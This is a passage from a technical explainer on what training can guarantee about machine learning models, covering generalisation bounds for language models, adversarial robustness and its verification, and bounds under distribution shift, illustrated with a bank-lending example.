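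Lotfi and colleagues bound an unusual quantity, the model's average log loss over every context that occurs in the data when the next token is drawn afresh from the true distribution. The bound does not cover new contexts, such as a prompt that nobody has written before. They argue that memorising the text would still not be enough to make this loss low, because many different tokens can follow a given context. In GPT-2 models of several sizes, an approximation of this quantity also closely tracked accuracy on other tasks.

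For LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, Lotfi and colleagues rounded each weight to 2 bits and obtained a bound of 4.28 bits per token. That corresponds to a geometric-mean probability of about one in 19 for the true next token. The version with 70 billion weights has a weaker bound, 6.39 bits or about one in 84, because its larger size raises the bound more than its better fit lowers it. Both bounds are non-vacuous because they are below 14.97 bits per token, the loss from guessing uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

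But uniform guessing is easy to beat. On another dataset, where uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, a model that uses only how common each token is, and ignores the context, already has a bound of 11.3. The best bound for GPT-2 there is 7.6, which shows that GPT-2 learned more than token frequencies. Knowing only that the bound was non-vacuous would not have shown this.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the method by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. In their worked example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is about 1.8, while a total of about 11 would be vacuous. The guarantee covers a rounded copy of the model whose predictions are mixed with a little uniform guessing, so that no token gets a probability near zero. They acknowledge that the guarantee concerns single tokens, and that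 the quality of generated text may matter more.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds for billion-parameter models. It describes a model by how it was trained instead of listing its weights. A "student" model samples candidate batches of training text from its own distribution, and a "teacher" model trained on real data determines which candidate the student is trained on. The trained student can be rebuilt exactly from its starting state and a record of which candidates were selected. Recording a selection takes few bits when the student and teacher nearly agree, so the description can be short even if the model is huge.

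The resulting bounds are better than those from an idealised 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. They also improve with scale when data and model size grow in proportion, which fits the observation that larger models generalise well. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling but its bound was best after roughly one pass, so the lowest training loss did not give the best guarantee. All these bounds apply to the student and not to the teacher, which is the model trained in the usual way.

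Other recent work proves bounds for narrower learning problems. If an engineer leaves a language model unchanged and only searches for a good prompt, the hypothesis class is the set of prompts. Searching over all 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 would still require about 44,000 examples under the finite-class formula with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative weights $P(h)$. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change that reinforcement learning makes to a pretrained model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the average loss of models that grade other models' answers, without using held-out data. A judge with a low average loss on one distribution of answers could still fail on answers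 designed to fool it.

### Equal scores, different models

Even a perfect bound on average loss would not determine which model the bank gets. If the cut-off can be any number, every value from just above 26 per cent to 33 per cent makes exactly one mistake on the eight borrowers. An applicant with a debt share of 29 per cent is approved under some of these cut-offs and refused under others, and the bank cannot use training loss to choose between them because it is the same for all of them.

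In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test set, but more than 2 points on pixelated versions of the images. They call this underspecification. They found the same pattern in networks that detect diabetic eye disease, whose scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

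Models trained with identical code and data can behave differently under some conditions even when their held-out scores are equal, so held-out testing cannot distinguish them. A stress test can, but only for the conditions its designer thought of. A guarantee about one trained model therefore does not automatically apply to a retrained copy.

Ordinary scores can vary too. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments 100 times each with different seeds. The widest spread in image classification was for the network ResNet101 on photographs of flowers, where the mean accuracy was 81 per cent but the best and worst runs were 9.02 points apart. At the other extreme, two pretrained networks varied by only 0.88 points on the same photographs. Networks that forecast time series produced almost three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers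 did. Among the image classifiers, a better average score did not reliably go with a smaller spread.

Part of the 9-point range probably comes from the small test set. With 1,020 test images, two models with the same true accuracy can get different scores because they are wrong about different images. This alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 1.2 points, compared with the 1.8 points that Coakley and Gundersen observed. So the true risks probably differ by less than the scores do. Still, a score from one training run describes only that run, and a provider who reports the best of a hundred runs has partly selected for luck.

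### Is risk minimisation enough for safety?

Varshney argues that a low training loss does not guarantee safety. He defines safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the uncertainty about them, where uncertainty means that even the probabilities are unknown. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) addresses only the risk. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), a longer version of the argument, grants that minimising risk automatically makes harm less likely. Varshney's case rests on four objections of unequal strength.

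One criticism of ERM is that standard losses measure prediction error and ignore harm to people. In lending, the applicant wants approval, the lender wants repayment and society wants fair treatment, but the usual loss reflects only the lender's view. This is a fair criticism of common practice, but ERM itself works with any loss that someone can write down. If the penalty for wrongly refusing a borrower is more than three times the penalty for a default, ERM switches from the 30 per cent cut-off to the 50 per cent one, which refuses none of the borrowers who repaid. But large penalties weaken the guarantee, because the bound grows with the range $\Delta$ of the loss. If the penalty for the worst error is five times as large, the bank needs 25 times as many examples for the same margin.

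A model used on only a few cases can have an actual error rate well above its risk. A diagnostic model with a 5 per cent error rate will misdiagnose at least two of ten patients about 9 per cent of the time. The same is true of a doctor with that error rate, and lowering the risk makes such bad runs rarer. No training objective can remove this chance variation, so a different objective helps only if some patients are predictably harder to diagnose than others. Training can then minimise the worst patient's expected loss instead of the average, though this usually raises the expected loss somewhat for everyone else.

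A more serious objection is that the training data may come from the wrong distribution. Every bound in this section assumes that future cases resemble the sample or, for language models, that the contexts are the same. If the bank's data come from the wrong population, collecting more from the same source only makes the bank more confident about that population. Varshney's worst-case objective helps only if the set of distributions it covers includes the true one.

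Varshney's remaining objection is that even when the training data come from the right distribution, some kinds of input are so rare that the data contain few or no examples of them. The model's behaviour on those inputs then depends on the hypothesis class and the training method. Suppose one applicant in a thousand has an unusual combination of features. A sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of these applicants, and getting all of them wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to a model's error rate. Giving them more weight in the loss helps if the sample contains some of them, but has no effect if it contains none.

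The bank could restrict the hypothesis class to rules that people can inspect, or let the model decline to predict and pass the case to a loan officer. Models usually decline when a case is close to the boundary between approval and refusal, but Varshney warns that this test is unreliable where there are no data. The boundary's position there is arbitrary, so a case can be far from it and the model can still be wrong. He recommends always sending rare combinations of features to a person, which requires the bank to detect rarity separately from the model's confidence.

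## Can robustness to small input changes be trained in, and can it be proved?

A model can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) mentions noise too faint to see that fools image-recognition systems, and small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars. Training can make such failures much rarer, but a guarantee requires a separate proof about the trained network. So far, these proofs work mainly for fairly small networks and very small changes.

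### Why an accurate model can be fragile

Write $U(x)$ for the set of variations of $x$ that the model should withstand, such as every input whose features each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Robust risk is the average loss after replacing each input with the worst member of its set:

$$R_U(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{z\in U(x)} \ell(h(z),y)\right]$$

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) use zero-one loss in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, so robust risk is the share of cases in which at least one allowed variation of the input produces a wrong answer.

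A linear classifier can have almost no ordinary risk and almost the maximum robust risk. Suppose it must distinguish two classes using 10,001 features, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. One strong feature averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other. The other 10,000 are weak, averaging +0.05 in the first class and −0.05 in the second. A rule that uses only the sign of the strong feature is wrong 2.3 per cent of the time. The linear rule with the lowest risk weights each feature by the strength of its signal and adds them up. Its score averages +29 or −29, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of about 5.4, so it is wrong less than once in ten million cases.

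Suppose someone can change every feature by up to 0.1, a tenth of the noise. The strong-clue rule's error rate rises only to 2.9 per cent. But for the rule that also uses the weak clues, the small changes add up. A change of $\varepsilon$ in each feature can move a linear score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.1 × (2 + 10,000 × 0.05) = 50.2. This takes the average score from +29 to about −21, and the rule is now wrong more than 99.99 per cent of the time. With enough data, plain ERM learns something very close to this rule, because its loss does not include altered inputs.

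### Adversarial training

Extended ERM can bring the altered inputs in by minimising the worst-case loss on the sample:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{z\in U(x_i)} \ell(h_\theta(z),y_i)$$

Montasser and colleagues call this robust ERM. We can find the inner maximum by hand for the bank's five rules. Suppose an applicant's debt share may be off by up to five points either way.

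| Cut-off | Empirical risk | Worst-case empirical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 40% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The 30 per cent cut-off does worse than before because borrower 3, at 26 per cent, can now move above it, and borrower 4, at 33 per cent, can move below it. Robust ERM selects 20 per cent because none of the eight borrowers is within five points of that cut-off, although it makes one more mistake on the unaltered records.

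For a neural network, adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with a search. The search starts from a random point in $U(x)$ and calculates how the loss changes with each pixel. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls the result back into $U(x)$ if it has left. After several steps, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The search is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. With ten search steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

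The search can miss the worst variation, so the loss that training minimises may be lower than the true worst-case loss. A low training loss therefore does not rule out a high loss on variations that the search missed. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of defences by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives a small demonstration with one adversarially trained network and 50 test images. The network's accuracy was 58 per cent under a PGD attack. On the same network, a stronger attack lowered accuracy to 54 per cent, and adding another attack lowered it to 52 per cent.

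Some defences only make the gradients uninformative, so the search for inputs that fool the network fails even though such inputs still exist. Croce and colleagues therefore accept only networks that have usable gradients and contain no randomness or optimisation loop. They test these networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and invite outsiders to submit better attacks. For one network from 2020, the original paper reported 58 per cent accuracy under attack, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.42 per cent.

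| Images and size of change | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best in the collection | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best in the collection | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best in the collection | 78.62% | 59.68% |

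A change of 8/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by up to 8. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories, and ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in a thousand categories. With ordinary training, the attacks succeeded on every test image. The best CIFAR-10 network withstands them on nearly three images in four, so the training procedure matters a great deal. But these figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could succeed on more images.

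### A class that robust ERM cannot learn

If the search always found the worst variation, robust ERM would minimise the true worst-case loss on the sample, but the result would still have to carry over to new cases. A finite VC dimension ensures this for ordinary loss, but Montasser and colleagues prove that it does not for robust loss. They construct a class with a VC dimension of 1 that no *proper* learning rule, meaning one that always picks a model from the class, can robustly learn.

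In outline, the construction uses $3m$ points so far apart that their sets $U(x)$ do not overlap. For every choice of $m$ of these points, the class has one classifier, which labels everything "plus" except for $m$ trap points, one close to each chosen point. No two classifiers share a trap, so only one classifier labels any given trap "minus". That classifier cannot label a second point both "plus" and "minus", so the class cannot label two points in all four ways, and its VC dimension is at most 1.

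Now suppose that the data come from only $2m$ of the points, all labelled "plus". One classifier has all its traps near the other $m$ points, so its robust risk is zero. A sample of $m$ examples covers at most half of the $2m$ points. Every classifier whose traps all lie near unseen points has zero robust risk on the sample, so the sample gives no way to distinguish the good one from the rest. At least $2m$ points are unseen, and the data come from at least half of those. So on average at least half of the chosen classifier's $m$ traps lie near points that the data come from, which makes its average robust risk at least a quarter. For any proper rule, there is a distribution of this kind on which the robust risk exceeds one eighth with probability at least one seventh. Combining such classes for every $m$ gives a single class, still with VC dimension 1, for which no sample size is enough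 for a proper rule.

An improper rule may return a model from outside the class, which solves the problem here. A majority vote of any three of these classifiers answers "plus" everywhere, because no two of them share a trap. Montasser and colleagues show that some improper rule works for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of $U$, although the number of examples it needs can be exponential in the VC dimension.

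The theorem shows that robust ERM fails for some classes, but the class in its proof is artificial, and the theorem does not prove that adversarial training must fail for neural networks. Robust ERM works if the class of robust losses has finite VC dimension. It also works for any finite class, because the union bound from the previous section also holds for robust loss. For that section's network with 11 million weights, however, the bound would require about 24 billion examples for a margin of five percentage points.

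The theorem means that the VC dimension of the hypothesis class no longer indicates how much data is enough, and a good robustness score in training may not carry over to new data. Montasser concludes that robust learning has to go beyond both ERM and uniform convergence.

Experiments also support this. According to Montasser and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial error can be much higher on new data than on training data, even when ordinary error is similar on both. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed two classes that form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. In this case, a fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, whatever $d$ is, but robust learning needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples. Going from the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to the 150,528 of a typical ImageNet input raises this lower limit nearly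 fivefold. The result holds for one family of distributions, so robust learning on real images could be easier or harder.

### Exact verification

Proving that one image is safe means covering every point in $U(x)$. With changes of up to 8/255, a CIFAR-10 image has $17^{3072}$ variations, a number with about 3,780 digits. That is too many to check individually, so verifiers use the structure of the network instead.

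Most networks that people verify use ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,z)$. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $z$. Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method, can find its worst value over $U(x)$. But there can be too many on-off patterns to check each one.

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU units, so it has up to $2^{300}$ activation patterns, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Many of these cannot occur on a given set of inputs, so a verifier can discard them early. Even so, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, recall that the original checks took from seconds to days,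 and that some never finished.

Guy Katz and colleagues, who ran those checks in 2017 with a verifier called Reluplex, also proved that the problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof encodes logic problems as networks, and one of the competition's benchmarks does the same with 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$".

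To build such a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For each clause $k$, let $s_k$ be the sum of its terms, here $a + (1-b) + c$. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s_k)$ outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. One output of the network is

$$y_1 = 1-\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(1-s_k)$$

which reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 would be a way to cheat, so a second output adds up $x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$ over all the inputs. This is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Proving that no input gives $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ then amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

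NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Modern verifiers use branch and bound. They first quickly compute a bound on the network's worst output, and if the bound settles the question, they stop. Otherwise they split the problem in two, for example by treating one unit as on in one half and off in the other, and do the same for each half. Given enough time, this always reaches an answer for a ReLU network, at least in exact arithmetic. The time needed depends mostly on how tight the bounds are.

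### Interval bounds and certified training

The bound that takes the least computation comes from tracking the smallest and largest value each unit could have. Take the function $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ in $[0,1]$. Each ReLU lies in $[0,1]$. Subtracting the largest possible value from the smallest gives −1, and the reverse gives 1, so the interval bound is $[-1,1]$. The true value is always 0. The bound is correct but loose because the method doesn't account for both terms depending on the same $x$.

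Splitting the input range helps. On $[0,0.5]$ and $[0.5,1]$ separately, the bound shrinks to $[-0.5,0.5]$, and with 100 pieces it is $[-0.01,0.01]$. But splitting each of five inputs into 100 pieces would produce ten billion boxes. Linear bounds usually work better. They bound each unit below and above by straight-line functions of the input. On $[0,1]$ both lines for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ are simply $x$, so the difference comes out as exactly 0. If a unit's input $z$ can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the upper line is $u(z-l)/(u-l)$ and the lower line is $\alpha z$, where the verifier can choose any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to tighten the final bound as much as possible.

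Certified training calculates an upper bound on the loss over all variations in $U(x)$ and trains the model to lower that bound, whereas adversarial training searches for a bad variation and trains on it. The true worst-case loss cannot exceed the bound, so for a classifier, a low enough bound on a training image proves that the correct class outscores every other class throughout $U(x)$.

Loose bounds make networks hard to train for certified robustness. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) trains one such network by raising the allowed input change from zero to 8/255 over the first half of training. Other methods combine the certified loss with an adversarial one, or train the network to imitate one that already resists attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) finds that imitation brings gains comparable to those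 of the best earlier methods, but requires extra computation.

The usual measure is certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the share of validation images for which a verifier proves robustness. Ladner and colleagues include recent results for seven-layer networks, each using 10,000 test images and allowing up to 1,000 seconds to verify each image. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 categories.

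| Images and size of change | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wider network | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the certified figure of 35.49 per cent is less than half of the 73.71 per cent that the best RobustBench network achieves under attack. The certified figure may not be the highest, because *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change with its input, as the unquestioned leaders at this setting. The gap could exist because the attacks missed bad inputs or because the verifier failed to find proofs that exist.

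Missing proofs explain very little of the gap for the certified network. The verifier left only 1.34 per cent of images undecided, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 35.49 and 36.83 per cent. Most of the gap must therefore come from comparing different networks. Certified training produced a network that is easy to verify but misclassifies 43 per cent of unaltered images. The RobustBench network is far more accurate, but its 73.71 per cent has not been proved.

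Missing proofs matter more at 2/255, where either network could be the more robust one. The wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent, compared with 66.04 to 72.62 per cent for the narrower network.

Proofs for individual images also support a guarantee about average robustness. If 35.49 per cent of 10,000 held-out images have a proof, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that more than 34.2 per cent of all images from the same distribution would have one. Adversarial training alone cannot supply such a bound on robust risk. But a standard test set no longer counts as held out once researchers have tuned their methods on it.

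### Randomised smoothing

Interval and linear bounds become looser as networks get deeper. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. It replaces a classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input $x$, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer.

Suppose $f$ gives the winning class with probability $p$ over the noise. Moving $x$ by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, so $p$ can fall only so far. In the worst case it falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The winning class keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which holds for every $r$ below

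$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Since nobody knows $p$ exactly, the calculation uses a lower confidence limit for it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* describes a typical set-up for CIFAR-10, with $\sigma = 0.25$. The classifier labels 100 noisy copies to choose the class, then 10,000 fresh ones to set a lower limit on $p$ with 99.9 per cent confidence. If 9,000 of the 10,000 receive the chosen class, the lower limit is about 0.89, and $R$ = 0.25 × 1.23 ≈ 0.31. If the limit is below one half, the classifier returns no prediction.

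The radius is a straight-line distance, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.31 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by only about 1.4/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74. Certifying that distance with the same noise would require $f$ to be wrong on at most about two in a trillion noisy copies, and confirming this would take trillions of copies. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

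The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a provider who deploys $f$ itself has no guarantee. Each certified prediction takes about 10,000 runs of the network. Each certificate also has up to a one in a thousand chance of being false, so around ten in 10,000 could be false. A certificate still covers every change within the radius, whereas sampling estimates such as RoMA measure how often random changes alter a prediction.

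The great advantage of this method is that it scales to large networks, because $f$ can be any network. The most successful versions for large images first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a different method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based ones, but reports that its certified accuracy on ImageNet is lower.

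### What the best verifiers can do

The annual competition VNN-COMP tests tools for verifying neural networks. In July 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on the main track's 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. A simple baseline, which tries a PGD attack and then linear bounds but never splits the problem, solved 1,551, a little under half.

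The 94 per cent figure does not apply to networks in general. Participants vote on which sets of problems enter the main track, and most of the networks are small. Almost a third of the problems come from a single set about sentence classifiers with around 4,000 weights. The vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights, is used in only 18 problems, and some involve changing only a single pixel.

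Verifiers also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from Agate, a newcomer. Agate's author blames a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous than false counterexamples, because running the network on a false counterexample exposes it. The competition therefore includes logic puzzles whose answers are known in advance, and networks with counterexamples planted where PGD is unlikely to find them. Eventually, the organisers want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

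A subtler problem is that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round at every step. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found counterexamples that worked on some hardware but not on others. When the organisers accepted violations to within a millionth, the number of wrong or unsupported answers from one tool rose from 55 to 437. For 2026 they standardised the software that checks counterexamples and required altered inputs to lie exactly within the allowed set. That makes the results reproducible, but very close to the decision boundary, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic can still fail for the program a provider runs.

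### What a certificate leaves out

According to CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 provides a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. The European bodies have had a project to adopt the text unchanged, and a review closed in January 2023. The stated scope does not include a minimum size of disturbance, so someone still has to choose $U(x)$, and the proof does not cover anything outside it.

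The range of input changes chosen for checking can be very narrow. In one set of competition problems, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. In the sentence-classification problems, a large language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier then checks a box around the numbers for several rewordings of the sentence. The proof covers only the small classifier that reads those numbers, not the language model that produces them, and it gives no guarantee for a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

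Robustness to one kind of change need not extend to another. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4 per cent of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 per cent correctly. Fog is an exception, since adversarial training helps on average across many types of corruption, but no one could have predicted this exception from the networks' robustness to small pixel changes.

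The set of input changes a model must withstand can also be too wide. If an applicant's debt share actually rises by ten points, the chance of repayment may fall, and a model required to give the same answer before and after the rise may have to be wrong in one case. The bank should therefore certify the model only against errors in the recorded figure, up to the largest size they could plausibly reach.

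A proof that a prediction is stable also does not show that it is right. A rule that refuses everyone is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy addresses this by counting only images that the network labels correctly, but that requires a known label, which the bank does not have for its next applicant. The 30 per cent cut-off refuses borrower 6, who repaid. Because this borrower's debt share is 44 per cent, no misstatement of up to 14 points would change the refusal, which gives it one of the widest certificates in the table.

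## Can training guarantee performance when conditions change?

A robustness certificate covers small changes to one applicant's record. The whole distribution of applicants can change in a recession or when the bank expands into a new region, and a bound on average error under the old distribution then no longer applies. Training can guarantee performance under such a distribution shift only for changes that someone has specified in advance.

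### Three kinds of shift

Suppose the bank knows the full distribution of its past applicants. Half had a debt share under 30 per cent, and 90 per cent of those repaid. Of the other half, 30 per cent repaid. The 30 per cent cut-off misclassifies 20 per cent of all applicants: 5 per cent are approved and default, and 15 per cent are refused but would have repaid.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of applicants changes, but people with the same features are as likely to default as before. In *label shift*, the overall default rate changes, but the features of defaulters and of repayers are distributed as before. In *posterior drift*, people with the same features become more or less likely to default.

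| Shift | Example | Error rate | Default rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 80% of applicants are over the cut-off, up from 50% | 26% | 10% |
| Label shift | 60% of applicants default, up from 40% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Posterior drift | A relief scheme helps heavily indebted borrowers, and 80% of them repay, up from 30% | 45% | 10% |

Under label shift, the error rate falls while the default rate among approved applicants doubles, so a bank that watched only accuracy would think its model had improved. Under posterior drift, the best policy changes too. Approving everyone would now be the wrong decision for only 15 per cent of applicants.

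The bank can adjust for covariate shift by reweighting its old records, which needs no new repayment data. People over the cut-off are now 1.6 times as common as before and people under it 0.4 times as common, so the new error rate is 1.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%. But *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) warns that such estimates vary a lot from sample to sample, and that the method cannot be used where the old data do not cover the new cases.

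The bank also has to know which shift has occurred, and it cannot tell from new application forms alone. Under the label shift in the table, 62.5 per cent of applicants are over the cut-off. A covariate shift could produce exactly the same mix of applicants, but the default rate among those approved would then stay at 10 per cent instead of rising to 20.

### Two futures that require opposite predictions

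An example adapted from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, shows an extreme case of this problem. Past borrowers are spread evenly over debt shares from 0 to 100 per cent, and all repaid except those between 70 and 90 per cent. The best single cut-off is to lend only below 70 per cent, which wrongly rejects only the tenth of borrowers above 90 per cent. If every new applicant has a debt share above 90 per cent, and they repay as past borrowers did, the same cut-off is wrong about all of them.

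The old records and the new application forms are identical in two possible futures. In the first, the new applicants repay, as past borrowers with debts like theirs did. Plain ERM's rule refuses them all and is always wrong, whereas reweighting the records towards people like them gives a rule that approves them all and is always right. In the second, the new applicants default, so plain ERM is always right and reweighting is always wrong.

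Ben-David and colleagues show that assuming covariate shift, which means that people with the same features behave as before, is not enough to rule out the second future. Suppose past borrowers' debt shares are all odd multiples of 0.01 per cent and new applicants' are all even multiples. No new applicant then has exactly the same features as any past borrower, so the assumption holds whatever the new applicants do. With dozens of features, exact matches are rare in practice too.

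For any rule, the error rates in the two futures add up to 100 per cent, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. The theorem is that for any learning method, and any number of old records and new application forms, there is a future in which the error rate is at least 50 per cent with probability at least one half. This is true even when some rule in the hypothesis class makes almost no errors on either population.

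Two assumptions together do restore a bound. Let $R_{\text{old}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ be a rule's error rates on the two populations. Then

$$R_{\text{new}}(h) \le R_{\text{old}}(h) + d + \lambda$$

For cut-off rules, $d$ is the largest difference between the two populations in the proportion of people whose debt share falls in any one interval. $\lambda$ is the lowest value of $R_{\text{old}} + R_{\text{new}}$ that any single rule in the class achieves. To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be a rule that achieves this value. On new applicants, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That rate is at most $d$ higher on new applicants than on old ones, and on old ones the rules disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

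Ben-David and colleagues prove that neither a small $d$ nor a small $\lambda$ is enough on its own, even under the covariate-shift assumption. In the example with two futures, $d$ is 0.9, so the bound is useless. The bank can estimate $d$ from application forms, but it has to assume that $\lambda$ is small because it cannot estimate $\lambda$ until some new applicants have repaid or defaulted.

A version of the bound in Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) shows what more data can achieve. With high probability, the excess risk of plain ERM on the new population is at most

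$$2C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})}{n}} + 2\,\mathbb{E}\,|f_{\text{old}}(x)-f_{\text{new}}(x)| + 2\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $f$ is the probability of repayment given the features, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest change in the share of applicants whose features fall in any given set. Only the square-root term shrinks as the bank collects more old records. The bound is valid but often overstates the excess risk. For the posterior drift in the table, the middle term alone is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, while the actual excess risk is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. For the covariate shift, the last term is 0.6, but the excess risk is zero because the old rule is still the best one.

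More unlabelled data from the new population can help in some settings, as Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. But they also prove that, even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The problem is worse with no information about the new population. According to *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022), if a way of representing the data is useful in one new population, there are infinitely many other populations in which it does worse than ignoring the features altogether.

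These theorems cover the worst case, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to new conditions clearly works in practice. A real recession is not chosen to make the bank's model fail. But a guarantee must explicitly rule out the conditions in which the model would fail, and data alone cannot rule them out.

### Minimising the worst average

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) puts the excluded and included futures into the training objective. The engineer chooses a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions, and training minimises the highest average loss over that set:

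$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(h_\theta(x),y)]$$

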